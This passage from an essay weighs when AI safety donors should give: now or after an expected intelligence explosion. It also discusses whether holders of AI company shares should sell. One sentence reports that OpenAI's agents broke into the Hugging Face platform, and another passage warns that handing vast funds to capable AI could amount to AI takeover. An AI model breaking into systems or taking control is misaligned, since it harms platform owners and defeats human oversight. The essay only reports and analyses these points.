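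This comparison measures how much good she does by the share of funding, which makes sense if each doubling of the field's budget does about as much good as the one before, whenever it happens. MacAskill's argument implies that a doubling will do more good during the explosion, when decisions matter most and AI workers can use the money at once. In the third case, waiting still does more good if a 1% increase in funding would do more than eight times as much good then as it does now. Nobody has measured this, so Manifund's argument shows how much more good later funding would have to do, but doesn't rule out that it will.

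Jeff Kaufman had made a similar argument before Anthropic went public. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he imagined that other donors would give his favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next, and that he had $200,000 to give over the two years. If he gave it all in the first year instead of half in each, the charity's funding would be 9% higher in the first year and only 1% lower in the second. Kaufman usually gives half his income, and he was considering using savings to give more before the new donors arrived. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

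The delayed $100,000 would have to grow to about $900,000 in twelve months to add 9% in the second year. Anthropic's shares did not grow that fast. Kaufman mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion in December 2025, and the company was worth five times that when it floated, before allowing for any new shares. So giving early would beat even that investment if the charity's funding grew tenfold. If the charity's funding only tripled, to $3 million, the $500,000 from the investment would add about 17%, and waiting would have been better.

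Kaufman noted that he could be wrong if Anthropic fails, if its employees can't sell their shares for a long time, or if they prefer to fund different things. The flotation has removed some of the doubt about selling. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill telling *The Sunday Times* that the money "will come online in a staggered way over the next year". If he is right, the best time to give ahead of the new donors is the next few months. A donor who spreads her gifts evenly until the end of 2029 will make most of them after the new money has arrived.

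### Work that takes years

Manifund also argues that donations made now create more opportunities to give later. A new organisation has to find out what to do, see whether it works, and earn the trust of people inside and outside it. Donors need practice too, because they can learn from past grants only if they have made some. MacAskill agrees that this preparation is valuable. Their main disagreement is that Manifund thinks ordinary grants already provide most of it, so donors who want to prepare should simply give more.

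The present shortage of grantmakers supports Manifund on this point. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that limited grantmaking capacity could delay the use of much of the new money by years. If a tenth of the Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes listed above went to AI safety at Manifund's pace, the field would receive $3.4 billion to $5.7 billion a year. Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers would each have to direct $57 million to $190 million a year, compared with $8 million to $17 million if the field now spends $500 million.

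The same figures show why MacAskill thinks a large donor should be careful. Nobody can multiply the number of competent grantmakers by ten in a year, and badly chosen grants could support projects that make AI more dangerous. But if there still aren't enough grantmakers when the explosion starts, money saved for it will be just as hard to spend well, unless AI systems can make good grants themselves. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a July 2026 event on the subject, predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

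GiveDirectly is one example of a charity preparing for new donors. It pays poor households through mobile phones, and some recipients need a phone first. Pollard reports that the charity raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each, so that it could grow quickly if the new donors appeared. Donors who wait until 2029 cannot fund that supply chain in time for it to be used in 2027.

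Some work on catastrophic risks has even longer delays. A Manifund reader gave the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Elections also have fixed dates. Manifund estimated that Americans would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and expected them to spend more in 2028. It thinks having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable, and a fund that waits until 2029 will have missed the chance to influence either election.

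### Would it be too late?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In a passage quoted by a Manifund reader, he gives three possibilities for when the saver spends her money. She may be dead, humanity may already have lost control, or things may be going well and funding may be so plentiful that hers hardly matters. He accepts that people can hedge between different futures, but thinks that anyone who expects an explosion soon should spend quickly to make it go well.

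Mowshowitz leaves out the case MacAskill cares about most, in which the outcome is still undecided during the explosion and more money could change it. If investments returned tenfold and a dollar spent then did as much good as a dollar spent now, waiting would do more good even if this case had only a little over a 10% chance. If crowding made each later dollar a fifth as useful, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

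Manifund doubts that people would still be in charge by then. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what she intends, run her foundation. Manifund thinks that waiting for much more capable AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The plan is circular, because donors can safely hand over their money only if somebody has already made AI trustworthy, which is the problem that much of the money is meant to solve. The objection is weaker for work that people can check, such as a mathematical proof or a design for a better air filter.

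Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply, traced part of the disagreement to what each side hopes to achieve. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in how good they are. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If the average future in which humanity survives is worth only 10, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.1 to the expected value. Raising that average to 11 adds 0.8. If the average is already 90, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.9, and there is little left to improve.

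A donor who agrees with MacAskill about this has more reason to save, because the choices that determine whether the future is good or mediocre may come during or after the explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has more reason to fund research now. As another reader noted, MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the July episode.

### Should AI shareholders sell now?

Many people who plan to give to AI safety own shares in AI companies, and have to decide whether to sell them or keep them because the price may rise a great deal. One argument for selling is that the shares will rise most if AI advances very quickly, which is when donors will most regret not having funded research earlier. This argument challenges the idea of holding the shares as insurance against rapid AI progress. The insurance works only if donors have time to spend the money while it can still help, so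 a donor who expects the rapid progress to last a few weeks should sell, and one who expects it to last several years has a reason to hold.

Rising AI share prices also enrich people who oppose AI regulation, since they often own AI shares too. If everyone's holdings grow tenfold, a campaign for regulation may face opponents with ten times as much money as before.

AI safety depends heavily on a few companies. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation are exposed to AI, and Chen suspects that large funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are as well. If AI shares fell by 80%, the co-founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and most of AI safety's other funders would lose money too. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that this might be fine, because money would matter less if AI had slowed down. That is partly true, but if progress later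 resumed, the field would still be missing the researchers who had lost their jobs.

Stan points out that this dependence creates a conflict of interest. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research's work helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If more of the money for such investigations comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' success. A funder might hesitate to support work that could halve the value of its own endowment. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but a fall in the share price would still reduce the nonprofit's budget.

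Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem. This is a strong objection to giving a young AI company new capital. It is a weaker objection to buying shares from another investor on the stock market, because the company receives none of that money, although a higher share price helps it raise more capital.

A shareholder could sell enough to fund the next few years of grants, move some of the rest into other investments, and keep the remainder. Before the flotation, Anthropic's shareholders had another reason to sell when they could, because the next chance might have been years away. That reason will mostly disappear when the employees' restrictions end in the spring.

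### Small donors and large ones

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The main reason is probably that large donors may struggle to find enough good grants, a problem small donors don't have. Suppose a donor has $20 billion for AI safety. Giving 30% of it by the end of 2029 would mean finding almost $2 billion of good grants a year, several times what the whole field spends now. Giving 5% by then would mean finding about $320 million a year, close to MacAskill's figure for what is available.

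The share-of-funding argument also works best for small donors, who can give before the large fortunes arrive without changing anyone else's plans. The owners of those fortunes are the new donors Kaufman wanted to get ahead of. If they all rushed to spend this year, the crowding would just happen sooner. They have to consider how much money the field can use well each year, which should rise as new organisations and grantmakers become ready.

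The situation in AI safety is nearly the reverse of Trammell's model, in which a small patient donor waits because impatient funders are spending too much too early. The large AI safety funders are about to spend much more than they do now, so a small donor who wants to fill the gaps should give before they do.

Even after the new money arrives, political work on AI could remain short of funds while well-known research charities have more than they can spend. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares and works with companies that run donor-advised funds. These funds can pay only American charities, which can do limited lobbying and cannot campaign for candidates. Federal law also limits how much any one person can give directly to a candidate. A small donor can support political work now from her ordinary bank account.
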